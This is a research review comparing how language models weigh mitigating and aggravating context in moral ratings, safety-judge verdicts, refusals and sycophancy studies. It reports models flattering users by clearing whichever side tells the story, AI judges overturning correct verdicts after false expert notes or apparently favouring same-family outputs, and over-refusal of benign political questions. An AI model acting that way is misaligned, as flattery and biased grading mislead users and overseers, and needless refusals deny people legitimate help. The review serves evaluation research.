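A further experiment showed that researchers can adjust how context affects a model by changing its internal activations. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on dilemmas with and without added context, recorded its activations, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the activations on new dilemmas made the context more influential. Subtracting it reduced the context's effect to zero and then reversed it, so the context made rule-breaking less likely. The changes lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks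 by 1 to 3 points.

This shows that the model can move toward the rule as well as away from it, but not that a reason to keep the rule would have as much effect as a reason to break it. The average gave no weight to dilemmas where context made rule-breaking less likely, so it reflects only shifts toward breaking the rule. The researchers tested the method on only one model.

### Emotions that help or hurt the narrator

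Experiments on emotion come closer to a two-sided test. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) used GPT-5.1 to add a positive emotion to one copy of each situation and a negative emotion to another. For example, the narrator feels either joy or remorse about buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

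The situations came from two sources. One was a set of 4,678 short descriptions of contested behavior from AITA. The other was a set of 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, half of them reasonable and half not. It is reasonable, for instance, to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner on an anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The average changes were:

| Model | Everyday conflicts, positive | Everyday conflicts, negative | Deserving claims, positive | Deserving claims, negative |
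|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +0.90 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +0.76 | −1.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.74 | −0.13 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +0.79 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.15 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.22 | −0.29 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.44 |

Qwen-3-8B had the two largest changes for everyday conflicts, +1.21 and −1.15. It looks nearly symmetric, but the other models vary. Across all seven, positive emotions raised the ratings of everyday conflicts by an average of 0.58 points and negative emotions lowered them by 0.32. For claims about what someone deserves, the average rise was 0.50 and the average drop was 0.54.

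Part of the apparent leniency in everyday conflicts comes from how Saim and Jiang grouped the emotions. They counted remorse as negative because it feels bad, but remorse usually made the act more acceptable. They counted relief as positive, but it often made the act less acceptable, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected to get into trouble. Without these two emotions, the average rise is 0.75 and the average fall is 0.63, so the gap shrinks by about half. A test of symmetry should sort emotions by what they imply about the person, and remorse is closer to a mitigating detail than an aggravating one.

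Limited room on the rating scale probably explains some of the rest. Saim and Jiang noticed a ceiling effect for reasonable claims: positive emotions raised them by no more than about 1.25 points, while negative emotions lowered them by as much as 2. They didn't correct for it, but the claims about what someone deserves, unlike the everyday conflicts, are split evenly between reasonable and unreasonable examples. The reasonable claims' limited room to rise and the unreasonable claims' limited room to fall would roughly cancel out, which may be why the average rise and fall were so similar.

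Saim and Jiang wanted the emotions to leave the facts unchanged, but some of their sentences give the narrator a good motive ("out of compassion") or a bad one ("out of anger"). Under the Path Model of Blame, both kinds of motive should affect how much blame an intentional act deserves. The researchers chose intense emotions for both groups, but they didn't check that the good motives were as strong as the bad ones.

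The instructions may also have enlarged the changes. Models saw all three versions together and were told to compare each emotional version with the original and consider how much the emotion changed its acceptability. A model that would have ignored the emotion in a separate conversation might have judged the versions differently here because the prompt implied a difference.

People responded differently, though the sample was tiny. Four raters judged 100 of the everyday conflicts. Their ratings averaged 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four raised ratings for positive emotions and lowered them for negative ones. All four, like most of the models, found acts more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse.

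### Emotion that has nothing to do with the act

Shaw and colleagues, whose work on AITA posts is covered in the previous section, also tested emotional distractions on short scenarios. The distracting passages were positive (such as a description of a pleasant picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work), or negative (such as a foul smell). They contain no information about the act or the person's motives, so a consistent judge should ignore them.

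In dilemmas with an obvious right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, adding a negative passage made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action. But the drop relative to a neutral passage was no more than about 9 points in any model, so at least 20 of Llama's 30 points came from adding a passage, whatever its tone. Saim and Jiang's experiment has no equivalent neutral version, so some of the shift they found could also be a response to the extra text.

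Positive passages generally made the right choice more likely, but their effects were smaller and less consistent. This could be because models that usually choose the obvious right answer have little room to improve. In more difficult dilemmas, passages shifted the probabilities by 10 to 21 points on average, but neither action was clearly right, so Shaw and colleagues didn't interpret the direction of the shifts.

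The passage's tone mattered more when models judged other people. Shaw and colleagues asked models whether everyday acts were good, acceptable or wrong, using 500 situations from Norm Bank, a different dataset from the NormBank described earlier. Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to answer "wrong" with a negative passage than with no passage, and 53 points more likely than with a neutral one. Positive passages tended to increase "good" answers, but by less.

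Negative passages made models less likely to do the right thing themselves and more likely to condemn other people. Because this isn't a general shift toward leniency or harshness, a model's own choices aren't a reliable basis for predicting how it will judge others.

The positive and negative passages were about equally far from the middle of a nine-point pleasantness scale. They are the most closely matched materials of any experiment in this section, but the scale does not measure moral strength. The results also come mostly from small models. GPT-4.1 responded less than the others, and Shaw and colleagues caution that the effects may not carry over to larger systems.

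Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce its effect, and it made some of them more sensitive to that context. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering didn't substantially reduce the effect either. In one case, it reasoned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which would affect what the user did next. The model seems to have predicted how a person in that mood would behave, when the question was what the person should do.

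### A good record and a bad one

The same confusion between predicting and judging affects how we should interpret an experiment on moral records. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked models to play a character such as Alex, who has received a €30 credit by mistake and can return all of it, half of it or none. Before the decision, the model read about something unrelated that Alex had done the previous week, which was good, bad or neutral. The researchers measured how much a good or bad record changed the probability of the most moral choice compared with a neutral record, in percentage points:

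| Model | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 |

A good record had a larger effect than a bad one in seven of the eight models, although both effects were negligible in OLMo 2 1B. On average, good records raised the probability by 3.4 points and bad ones lowered it by 1.5. Good records also had the larger effect on log-odds in every model, including OLMo 2 7B, where the difference was very small.

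La Cava and Tagarelli call the effect asymmetric, but they didn't test the asymmetry directly. A good record had a statistically clear effect in five models and a bad record in none, which doesn't establish that the two effects differ in size. La Cava and Tagarelli also report the gap between good and bad records, about 15 points for Gemma 2 9B, but that gap measures the record's total influence. A test of symmetry should instead add the signed effects and check whether the sum could plausibly be zero. For Gemma 2 9B, the sum is 9.7 − 5.6, or 4.1 points.

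In Gemma 2 9B, the probability of the moral choice could fall much further than the 5.6 points that a bad record produced. Using a method similar to the one in the Contextual MoralChoice study, La Cava and Tagarelli changed the model's internal activations and lowered that probability by 16.4 points. A lack of room to fall therefore probably doesn't explain why bad records had so little effect, at least in this model.

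However, the good and bad records may have differed in strength. Human annotators had agreed on whether each past act was good, bad or neutral, but nobody matched how good the good acts were to how bad the bad ones were.

General positivity also had an effect. In three models, a pleasant event with no moral content made the moral choice more likely, and in three models a good deed by someone other than Alex, the decision-maker, had the same effect. Inferences about Alex's character therefore can't fully explain these models' responses.

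La Cava and Tagarelli also gave models up to three past good or bad acts at once. More good acts generally made the moral choice more likely, but additional bad acts usually had little effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, several bad acts even made the moral choice slightly more likely, as if Alex were making up for the past. The past acts were unrelated to the present decision, so these results don't show that models ignore repetition of the same offense, such as keeping several mistaken refunds, as an aggravating detail.

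The experiment measures the model's choice of what Alex will do, not how much blame Alex would deserve for keeping the money. A good record can make honesty more likely without excusing dishonesty. Someone might even blame a usually honest person more for keeping the money, because that person clearly knew better.

### What a patient knew

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, did ask models about blame. In their main experiment, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of behavior that harms health, while Patient B has smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. The researchers changed what Patient B knew about the risk to the kidneys:

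- The patient knew about the risk.
- The patient did not know, but could easily have found out, and most people in the community did know.
- The patient did not know and had no easy way to find out, and most people in the community were unaware too.
- Somebody had wrongly told the patient that there was no such risk.

Twelve models were tested, seven of them both with and without extended thinking. The models assigned much less responsibility and fault when the patient had no access to the facts, but distinguished little between a patient who knew the facts and one who could easily have found them out. People's ratings barely changed across these three conditions. The models judged a badly advised patient about as leniently as one without access, whether the advice came from a person or an AI system. There are no comparable human ratings for bad advice.

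For a rough test of symmetry, we can use the patient who could easily have found out as the baseline. Actual knowledge is then an aggravating detail, and lack of access is a mitigating one. The aggravating detail changed models' ratings only slightly, while the mitigating detail lowered them sharply, which looks like a tendency toward leniency.

The mitigating and aggravating details are unlikely to be equally strong. A smoker who misses a risk that everyone else in town knows about is already nearly as blameworthy as one who knows it, whereas a smoker who could not have known is much less blameworthy. The researchers didn't match the details for strength or adjust for how far ratings could still rise. If ratings were already high for the smoker who could have found out, they had little room to increase.

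Models assigned less fault overall than people did when asked whether Patient B was to blame for not receiving the kidney. Their greater sensitivity to knowledge is therefore more striking, because they lowered their ratings more despite having less room to do so. However, their low average rating does not show whether they respond symmetrically to mitigating and aggravating details.

The models' decisions followed a different pattern from their ratings. In a related experiment, people and models rated Patient B almost equally responsible for the harmful behavior (4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale). Yet 67.6% of people would give the kidney to Patient A, compared with 9.4% of responses from models using extended thinking and 24.7% from models without it. Most models preferred to decide at random. They also rated deciding based on Patient B's behavior as more unfair than people did (5.6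 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

Models may recognize an aggravating fact and still decide that it shouldn't determine who gets treatment. Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind random choices. Most responses that had rated the patient highly responsible acknowledged this and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. If the researchers had recorded only who got the kidney, most models would have seemed unaffected by the patient's behavior.

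Patient B's knowledge still affected the decision in models that would choose between the patients. Among those without extended thinking, the share of responses giving the kidney to Patient A fell from 37.4% when Patient B knew the risk to 12.6% when Patient B had no access to the facts. An excuse can therefore change a model's decision as well as its rating, provided the model factors blame into its decisions.

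Hosseini and colleagues also varied whether Patient B had stopped or continued the harmful behavior after the diagnosis. Models and people both assigned less responsibility to patients who had stopped, especially for being denied the kidney. The difference was much larger for some models than for people. But every patient had either stopped or continued, so we can't tell whether stopping reduced blame or continuing increased it. A version that left out what the patient did after the diagnosis would show how much each detail contributed.

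## Do safety judgments move as readily towards "unsafe" as towards "safe"?

Companies use language models for two kinds of safety judgment. In grading, a model decides whether what someone else has written or done is acceptable, and the harsh verdict is "unsafe". In answering, it decides whether to help with a request, and the harsh verdict is a refusal. A model could be strict at one task and lenient at the other, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

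Most of the grading studies change the rules or add someone's opinion rather than a mitigating or aggravating fact. In one of them, false reports of failure misled judges more often than false reports of success, but the two kinds of report weren't equally strong. The studies of whether models answer or refuse compare harmful requests with benign ones. They don't include a neutral version of the same request, so they can't show whether harmful context raises refusals more than benign context lowers them.

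### Strict and lenient rubrics

Developers who test AI agents often have a second model read the record of what an agent did, compare it with a written policy, and label it safe or unsafe. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how these judges respond to changes in the policy, or rubric. They wrote a strict and a lenient version covering the same six kinds of misconduct, such as fraud and sharing a user's data without permission. The strict version used absolute terms and told the judge to label doubtful cases unsafe. The lenient version used qualified terms and told the judge to lean toward safe in borderline cases. Five judges each assessed 200 records under both versions:

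| Judge | Verdicts that differed | Unsafe under strict, safe under lenient | Safe under strict, unsafe under lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Of the 516 verdicts that differed, 515 went in the expected direction. Chance can't explain this, because the judges' noise floors were between 0.7% and 6.8%. Four of the judges were also tested on records from another benchmark and with a second pair of policies, and no verdict went in the wrong direction in either test.

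However, this result doesn't show whether the judges respond symmetrically. Weng and colleagues report the change from the strict policy to the lenient one, but the judges assessed each record separately under each policy. Reversing the comparison would therefore give the same numbers, with the records that moved from unsafe to safe counted as moving from safe to unsafe.

The comparison lacks a midpoint, so, like Jhang's average, it can't show how much of the movement was in each direction. Suppose DeepSeek V3.2 labeled 90% of the records unsafe under the strict policy and 19.5% under the lenient one. If a neutral policy gave 80%, the lenient wording would account for 60.5 of the 70.5 points. If it gave 30%, the strict wording would account for 60. Weng and colleagues used a standard policy in their other experiments, so their data may contain a usable midpoint, although the strict policy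 may differ from it more than the lenient one does.

A comparison with people suggests that the judges changed their verdicts too often. Each record had two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and the two labels agreed for 150 of the 200 records. Yet DeepSeek V3.2 changed its verdict on 68.0% of those 150 records, GPT-5.4-mini on 58.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 31.3% and Gemini 3 Flash on 30.0%. The comparison is rough because the human labelers used their own two standards, which may have been more similar to each other than the two policies were.

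Weng and colleagues also reworded a policy without changing its meaning. This rewording changed at most about 10% of a judge's verdicts beyond its noise floor, and none for GPT-5.6-sol, whereas the switch from strict to lenient changed at least 32%. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength".

Some of the smaller changes pushed verdicts in one direction. When the researchers added irrelevant details such as version numbers and review dates to the policy, four judges changed 43 of 800 verdicts, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. The researchers suspect that official-looking text makes a policy seem stricter. The imbalance could also depend partly on how many verdicts were safe to begin with. Describing safe behavior before unsafe behavior moved three of the four judges toward "safe".

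### More detailed instructions

If official-looking text can make judges stricter, longer instructions might too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested this with ten models on a task about correctness instead of safety. For each of 600 difficult questions, the judge received another model's answer and the verified answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The shortest prompt contained only a minimal instruction, while the longest added detailed rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure.

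Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that wrongly passed an answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and nine of the ten models became stricter. Reducing reasoning before the verdict made almost no difference.

The change is small in absolute terms, because the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average and each made only about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With the shortest prompt, a typical judge would wrongly pass about 17 answers and wrongly fail 4. With the longest, it would be slightly stricter, wrongly passing about 11 and wrongly failing 10.

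An even split of errors also doesn't make a judge even-handed. Suppose 400 of the 600 answers were wrong. A judge that passed 11 of those and failed 10 of the 200 correct answers would be more likely to fail a correct answer (5.0%) than to pass a wrong one (2.8%).

Differences between models were larger. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, some models erred only by wrongly passing answers, while others erred only by wrongly failing them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may have favored the answers because another Gemini model wrote them.

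In one task, more detailed prompts made judges milder. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked the models to rate how toxic 521 sentences were, which is closer to a safety judgment. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models' ratings were on average 0.31 points more severe than people's, after conversion to a seven-point scale. The models may have treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the range. More detailed prompts reduced this gap.

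### False reports of failure and success

Besides a rubric, a judge may also be given someone else's conclusion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mistaken opinion is more persuasive when it is negative. Their judges decided whether AI agents had completed a task, so this study also tested correctness rather than safety. The judges could check the work themselves by running code, opening files or searching the web.

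Each judge first graded the work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note, attributed to an expert, that contradicted this verdict, and had the judge grade the work three more times. The main results cover cases where the original verdict was right and the note was therefore false:

| Type of task | Correct passes that became fails | Correct fails that became passes |
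|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Organizing files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 21% | 36% |

False reports of failure were more damaging for four of the five types of task, by 23 to 39 percentage points. Each column includes only verdicts that could move in the direction it measures, so starting verdicts don't distort these figures as they do an ordinary flip rate. Brown and colleagues therefore call the gap a genuine directional bias.

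The positive note made a stronger claim than the negative one, though. It said that the agent had met *all* of the requirements, whereas the negative note said that it had left *some* unmet. The negative claim is easier to believe about a long task. Even if a judge gives each of ten requirements an independent 98% chance of being met, the chance that at least one is unmet is about 18%. A judge that has found a fault can accept the positive claim only by dismissing that fault.

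One example shows how easily a judge can find grounds for failing good work. An agent had to identify five musical instruments in a museum collection, and called one a huqin where the museum called it an erhu. The judge found that an erhu is a type of huqin. Without the note, it considered the broader name a minor inaccuracy and passed the work, but with the note it treated the name as an error and failed the work. The original verdict was close, since one of the three runs without a note also failed the work.

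The strength of a note's wording can matter as much as its direction. The confident expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts, while a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11%. This nearly threefold ratio is larger than the ratio between the two columns for databases and about the same as the one for organizing files. A mismatch in strength between the negative and positive notes could therefore explain much of the asymmetry.

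### Why one dataset reversed

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, showed the opposite pattern. Brown and colleagues call it "pass-heavy", meaning that most of the repairs succeeded. A high share of passes can't change the two rates directly, since each has its own denominator, but it could contribute to the reversal indirectly.

A judge can look lenient even if it gives reports of success and failure equal weight. In a dataset where most work succeeds, failed work may also look successful. For example, an agent that failed to fix a bug may still have passed its own tests and reported that it finished. The judge may then be very confident in its correct passes but only slightly confident in its correct fails. Suppose it gives a good repair a 0.95 probability of success and a bad one 0.40, and passes anything above 0.50. A false report of failure that divides the odds by 3 lowers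 0.95 to 0.86, which is still a pass. A false report of success that multiplies the odds by 3 raises 0.40 to 0.67, which turns a correct fail into a pass.

This fits Brown and colleagues' suggestion that passing tests make a correct verdict of "pass" hard to overturn. They also suspect that this widely used benchmark may have been in some judges' training data. That could make such a judge treat success as the likely outcome of a repair, even though it grades repairs one at a time.

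The 36% is also less precise than it looks, because a pass-heavy dataset contains few correct fails. Across the four judges, the notes overturned 332 of 1,537 correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified. That is 21.6%, close to the 21% rate for correct passes, so nearly all the correct verdicts must have been passes. If the published rates combine the four judges' verdicts, rounding allows for at most about 110 correct fails, and several of these may be different judges' verdicts on the same piece of work.

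This dataset supplied about half of all the work that the judges graded, so it strongly affects the results for each judge:

| Judge | All tasks: passes overturned | All tasks: fails overturned | Without software repairs: passes overturned | Without software repairs: fails overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 25% | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36% | 13% | 33% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 12% | 29% | 12% |
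| Qwen3-235B | 23% | 28% | 55% | 24% |

With all tasks included, two judges were more vulnerable to false reports of failure, one was roughly symmetric, and one leaned slightly the other way. Without the software repairs, all four were more vulnerable to false reports of failure. Sonnet's results changed especially sharply because the notes overturned only 3% of its correct verdicts on the software repairs. A Sonnet 4.6 agent had produced those repairs, so the judge may have favored them.

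*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that one kind of outside information, statements about a verdict's consequences, generally made three judges of AI responses more lenient rather than harsher.

### What a test of refusals needs

When a model decides whether to answer, the person who supplies the context usually wants the answer. A refusal is also harder to interpret than a label, because a model may answer part of a request or add a warning, and it may refuse because of a fixed rule rather than suspicion about the user.

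A direct test would put the same request, such as how to open a locked car, in three contexts. In the neutral context, the user adds nothing. In the benign one, the user adds that their own keys are inside, and in the harmful one, that the car belongs to a neighbor who doesn't know about the plan. The test would compare how much the harmful context raises the refusal rate with how much the benign context lowers it.

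The result would depend heavily on the choice of requests, because a detail changes the decision only if it moves the request across the model's threshold for refusing. An even-handed model would look harsh if tested on ordinary questions and lenient if tested on questions it already refuses.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing requests that the model refuses about half the time, or by asking the model for the probability of harm as well as recording its decision. They also need people to judge the same versions of each request, because a refusal in a harmful context is often correct.

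### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Boundary pairs provide some of this information. Each pair contains a harmful and a benign request on the same topic, so a model can't score well by refusing or accepting everything about that topic. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used them in *Safety for Whom?* to study political persuasion. They wanted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for propaganda and manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics.

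They tested the model on 1,539 harmful requests and 1,539 benign counterparts. The two versions of the model differ in whether the researchers had included similar pairs in its training:

| Version of the model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without boundary pairs in training | 91.88% | 32.94% |
| With boundary pairs in training | 87.72% | 4.16% |

The first version refused nearly all harmful requests but also about a third of the benign ones. The second refused far fewer benign requests and only slightly fewer harmful ones.

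The second version was better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, not just more likely to answer. The log-odds of refusal fell by 2.43 for benign requests and by 0.46 for harmful ones. If they had fallen by 2.43 for harmful requests as well, the model would have refused only 50% of those requests instead of 87.72%. A test that used only benign requests would have shown the same fall in refusals, but not whether refusals of harmful requests had fallen as much.

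Still, boundary pairs don't measure symmetry, because López-Ávila and colleagues include no neutral version of each request. If the second version of the model refused neutral requests about 36% of the time, harmful and benign intent would shift the log-odds of refusal by equal amounts. If it refused them only 5% of the time, nearly all the movement would be toward refusal.

The two prompts in each pair also involve different tasks. Writing propaganda is a different task from answering a factual question about the same election, whereas opening a locked car is the same task whoever owns the car. A model could therefore separate the boundary pairs perfectly by recognizing forbidden tasks, even if it ignored every explanation a user gave. The results also cover only one topic and one small model, so they don't establish how other systems treat benign and harmful requests.

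### Stated and inferred aims

People usually state an innocent purpose but are less likely to state a harmful one, and models respond less reliably to aims they have to infer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models gave safe responses to an average of 95% to 100% of harmful requests that stated their aim, but only 40% to 60% of those whose aim the models had to infer.

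A symmetry test should therefore make the benign and harmful aims equally explicit. If the benign aim is stated and the harmful one only implied, a model may look lenient because it missed the implication. But stating both may make the model look more cautious than it would be with real users, who seldom admit to bad intentions.

The two aims aren't equally credible even when both are stated openly, because a user who wants help has a reason to claim that the keys are inside the car and a reason not to admit that the car belongs to a neighbor. Researchers could test whether this explains a difference by having someone with no stake in the answer supply the same information, as with excuses and admissions in moral judgments.

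## Does sycophancy explain the differences?

Users who describe their own quarrels usually include excuses for their behavior. If a model tends to side with its user, it may give those excuses more weight than they deserve and so look lenient. But a model that is lenient with everyone would look the same when it judges the user. Researchers can tell the two apart only by changing who asks about the quarrel.

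The results show that some models tend to favor the user, especially older and smaller ones. There is much less evidence that this tendency leads them to give mitigating details more weight than aggravating ones.

### What sycophancy predicts

Three people might ask a model about the woman who scraped a parked car and drove off to get her son to hospital: the woman herself, the owner of the car, or a bystander with no stake in the matter. General leniency and sycophancy predict different weights for the hospital trip:

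| Who asks | A generally lenient model | A sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Gives the excuse too much weight | Gives the excuse too much weight |
| A bystander | Gives the excuse too much weight | Gives the excuse its proper weight |
| The car's owner | Gives the excuse too much weight | Gives the excuse too little weight |

The sycophantic model does the opposite with an aggravating detail, such as the woman's glance to check for witnesses. It gives the glance too little weight when the woman asks and too much when the owner asks.

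A model can also favor its user without weighing any detail differently. Suppose it would normally give the bare case a 0.80 probability of "wrong", but shifts the log-odds by 0.8 in favor of whoever is asking. The probability is then 0.64 when the woman asks and 0.90 when the owner asks. If the hospital trip lowers the log-odds by 0.98 in both conversations, the probabilities fall to 0.40 and 0.77. With a threshold of 0.50, the same shift changes the verdict for the woman but not for the owner.

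Most of the available studies compare only verdicts, so they can show that a model leans toward its user, but not that it weighs mitigating and aggravating details unequally. To show unequal weighting, researchers would have to add each detail to the same case and vary who asks.

### Clearing both sides of a conflict

The best-known test presents each conflict from both sides. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 AITA posts whose narrators the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. Eleven models read the two versions separately and answered only "YTA" or "NTA". On average, they answered "NTA" to both versions in 48% of the pairs.

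A model might clear a narrator the forum condemned because its moral norms differ from the forum's. If so, it should blame the other party when that person tells the story. The pairs rule out this explanation, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models affirm whichever side the user takes.

However, general leniency would produce the same result. Without the forum's "no assholes here" label, a model that blamed neither party would have to answer "NTA" to both versions, and would count as sycophantic even though its judgments were consistent. Researchers could distinguish leniency from sycophancy by also asking the model, in each version, whether the other person was at fault. A sycophantic model would blame the other person each time, while a lenient one would blame nobody.

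Retelling a story can also change its details. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, quote two versions of a story in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went for a "much-needed" night with coworkers. That detail is slightly mitigating, and a fair judge might respond to it no matter who was asking.

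Klem and Peters repeated the test on 1,000 pairs with newer models. They reached each model both through its API, the connection that developers and researchers use, and through the ordinary chat website. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators:

| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
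| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Through the API, three of the four models cleared both sides far less often than the 48% average in the earlier study. But the chat versions of those three did so about twice as often as the API versions. Random variation is unlikely to explain this gap, since three runs on the chat websites gave the same result for 91.4% of pairs. Chat websites may add instructions that encourage warmth, though the study couldn't identify the cause. Most research uses the API, so it may understate how often ordinary users hear that they did nothing wrong.

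Extended reasoning may also reduce the effect. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* audited the same benchmark and found less of this behavior in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

*ELEPHANT* also scores the tone of replies, for example whether they validate the user's feelings or soften criticism. Those scores are poor evidence about verdicts. Isley and colleagues took forum comments that blamed the narrator and had a model rewrite them to acknowledge the narrator's perspective. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as considerably more sycophantic.

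### Judging a stranger

If a model favors its user, it should be harsher when the same story concerns someone else. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested this with ambiguous social situations, such as a puzzling exchange between a teacher and a student. Replies adopted the narrator's interpretation for 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones. Sycophancy would produce a difference in this direction, but with so few prompts it could easily be due to chance.

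The larger test by Isley and colleagues, which compared first-person and neutral versions of AITA posts, found no such lean in three recent frontier models and a modest one in Llama 4 Scout. This seems to conflict with the high rates at which models clear both sides, but Isley and colleagues kept the facts and changed who presented them, while the opposing versions in *ELEPHANT* also changed what the narrator chose to say. Models may therefore clear both sides in some cases because they are generally lenient or are responding to a different account, rather than because they favor the user.

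The two sets of results also cover different models, so this explanation is tentative. Isley and colleagues caution that the frontier models they tested may still defer to users in other ways. Their test varied the user's place in the conflict but did not have the user argue for a verdict.

### Hearing the story in conversation

Most tests give a model the whole story at once, although people often tell it over several messages. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) split 100 AITA posts into short pieces and gave them in order to seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. At intervals, it measured the probability each model assigned to the poster being at fault.

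In the passive condition, the model received the pieces with only neutral acknowledgments between them. In the active condition, a second model played the poster and the tested model replied as an adviser. The simulated poster told the story in one of three styles: neutral, conceding (with added self-blame), or defending (with added grievance and justification).

Models assigned a lower probability to the poster being at fault in conversation. The effect was strongest early on, when they had mostly background information. Larger models moved closer to their passive judgments as the evidence accumulated, while smaller ones tended to keep favoring the poster.

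This pattern could reflect either an initial bias that evidence gradually corrects or a constant bias, since both could produce much the same curve. Shifting the log-odds by 0.8 lowers a probability of 0.50 by 19 points, a probability of 0.90 by 10 points, and one of 0.95 by less than 6, so the same bias has less visible effect when the evidence against a poster is strong. Reporting the gap in log-odds at each stage would show whether the bias had shrunk.

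By the end of the exchange, conversation had made the models less accurate when the forum blamed the poster and more accurate when it did not. These changes largely canceled out in the average error, except in two of the Qwen models.

Samanta and colleagues also found no significant effect of the conceding and defending styles on the final verdict, but they measured this with the same kind of average. Let p be the average probability of fault in cases where the forum blamed the poster, and q the average in cases where it cleared them. With equal weight on the two kinds of case, the error is

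½ [(1 − p) + q]

The error would stay the same if a defending style lowered both p and q by 10 points, because the first term would rise by 0.10 and the second would fall by 0.10. The result therefore shows that style made little difference to accuracy, but it can't rule out the general shift toward or away from the poster that sycophancy would produce.

The posters' style did change the replies. When posters blamed themselves, models pushed back against that blame in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% in the other styles. Llama 3B told one apologetic poster that they had done nothing wrong, although the forum had found them at fault. Defensive posters received more one-sided sympathy. A model acting as judge rated 72% of the supportive behavior toward them as unwarranted by the evidence available at that point in the conversation, compared with 56% for conceding posters.

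These results fit sycophancy better than general leniency, because a generally lenient model should have been just as lenient in the passive condition. But besides changing the model's relationship to the poster, conversation reworded the evidence and left the model's own sympathetic replies in view, which may have influenced its later judgments. A simulated conversation with the other party would help separate these causes. If the model then became harsher on the original poster, neither general leniency nor conversation alone could explain the change.

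### Pushing in both directions

A model that simply defers to its user should shift its answers equally far whichever option the user prefers. Blandfort and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea in a "direction-flipped audit." They gave five families of models a choice between two options, first without a cue, then with a cue favoring one option, and then with a matching cue favoring the other. One of the seven types of cue stated the user's preference ("I personally would prefer to save..."). The others included emotional appeals, reported surveys and examples of earlier choices.

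Let s(A) be the change in log-odds toward option A after a cue for A, and s(B) the change toward B after a cue for B. Their average measures how strongly cues move the model's answers, and the difference, s(B) − s(A), measures how much larger the effect is for B than for A. Pure deference would give a high average and a difference of zero.

Many differences were not zero, even when the model had seemed neutral without a cue. The researchers counted a case as neutral if they could detect no preference between the options, and tested each combination of model, scenario and cue separately:

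| Test | Apparently neutral cases with a significant asymmetry | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which group of people to save | 44.4% | 43.0% |
| BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes | 39.3% | 28.6% |
| DailyDilemmas, everyday value conflicts | 8.8% | 3.4% |

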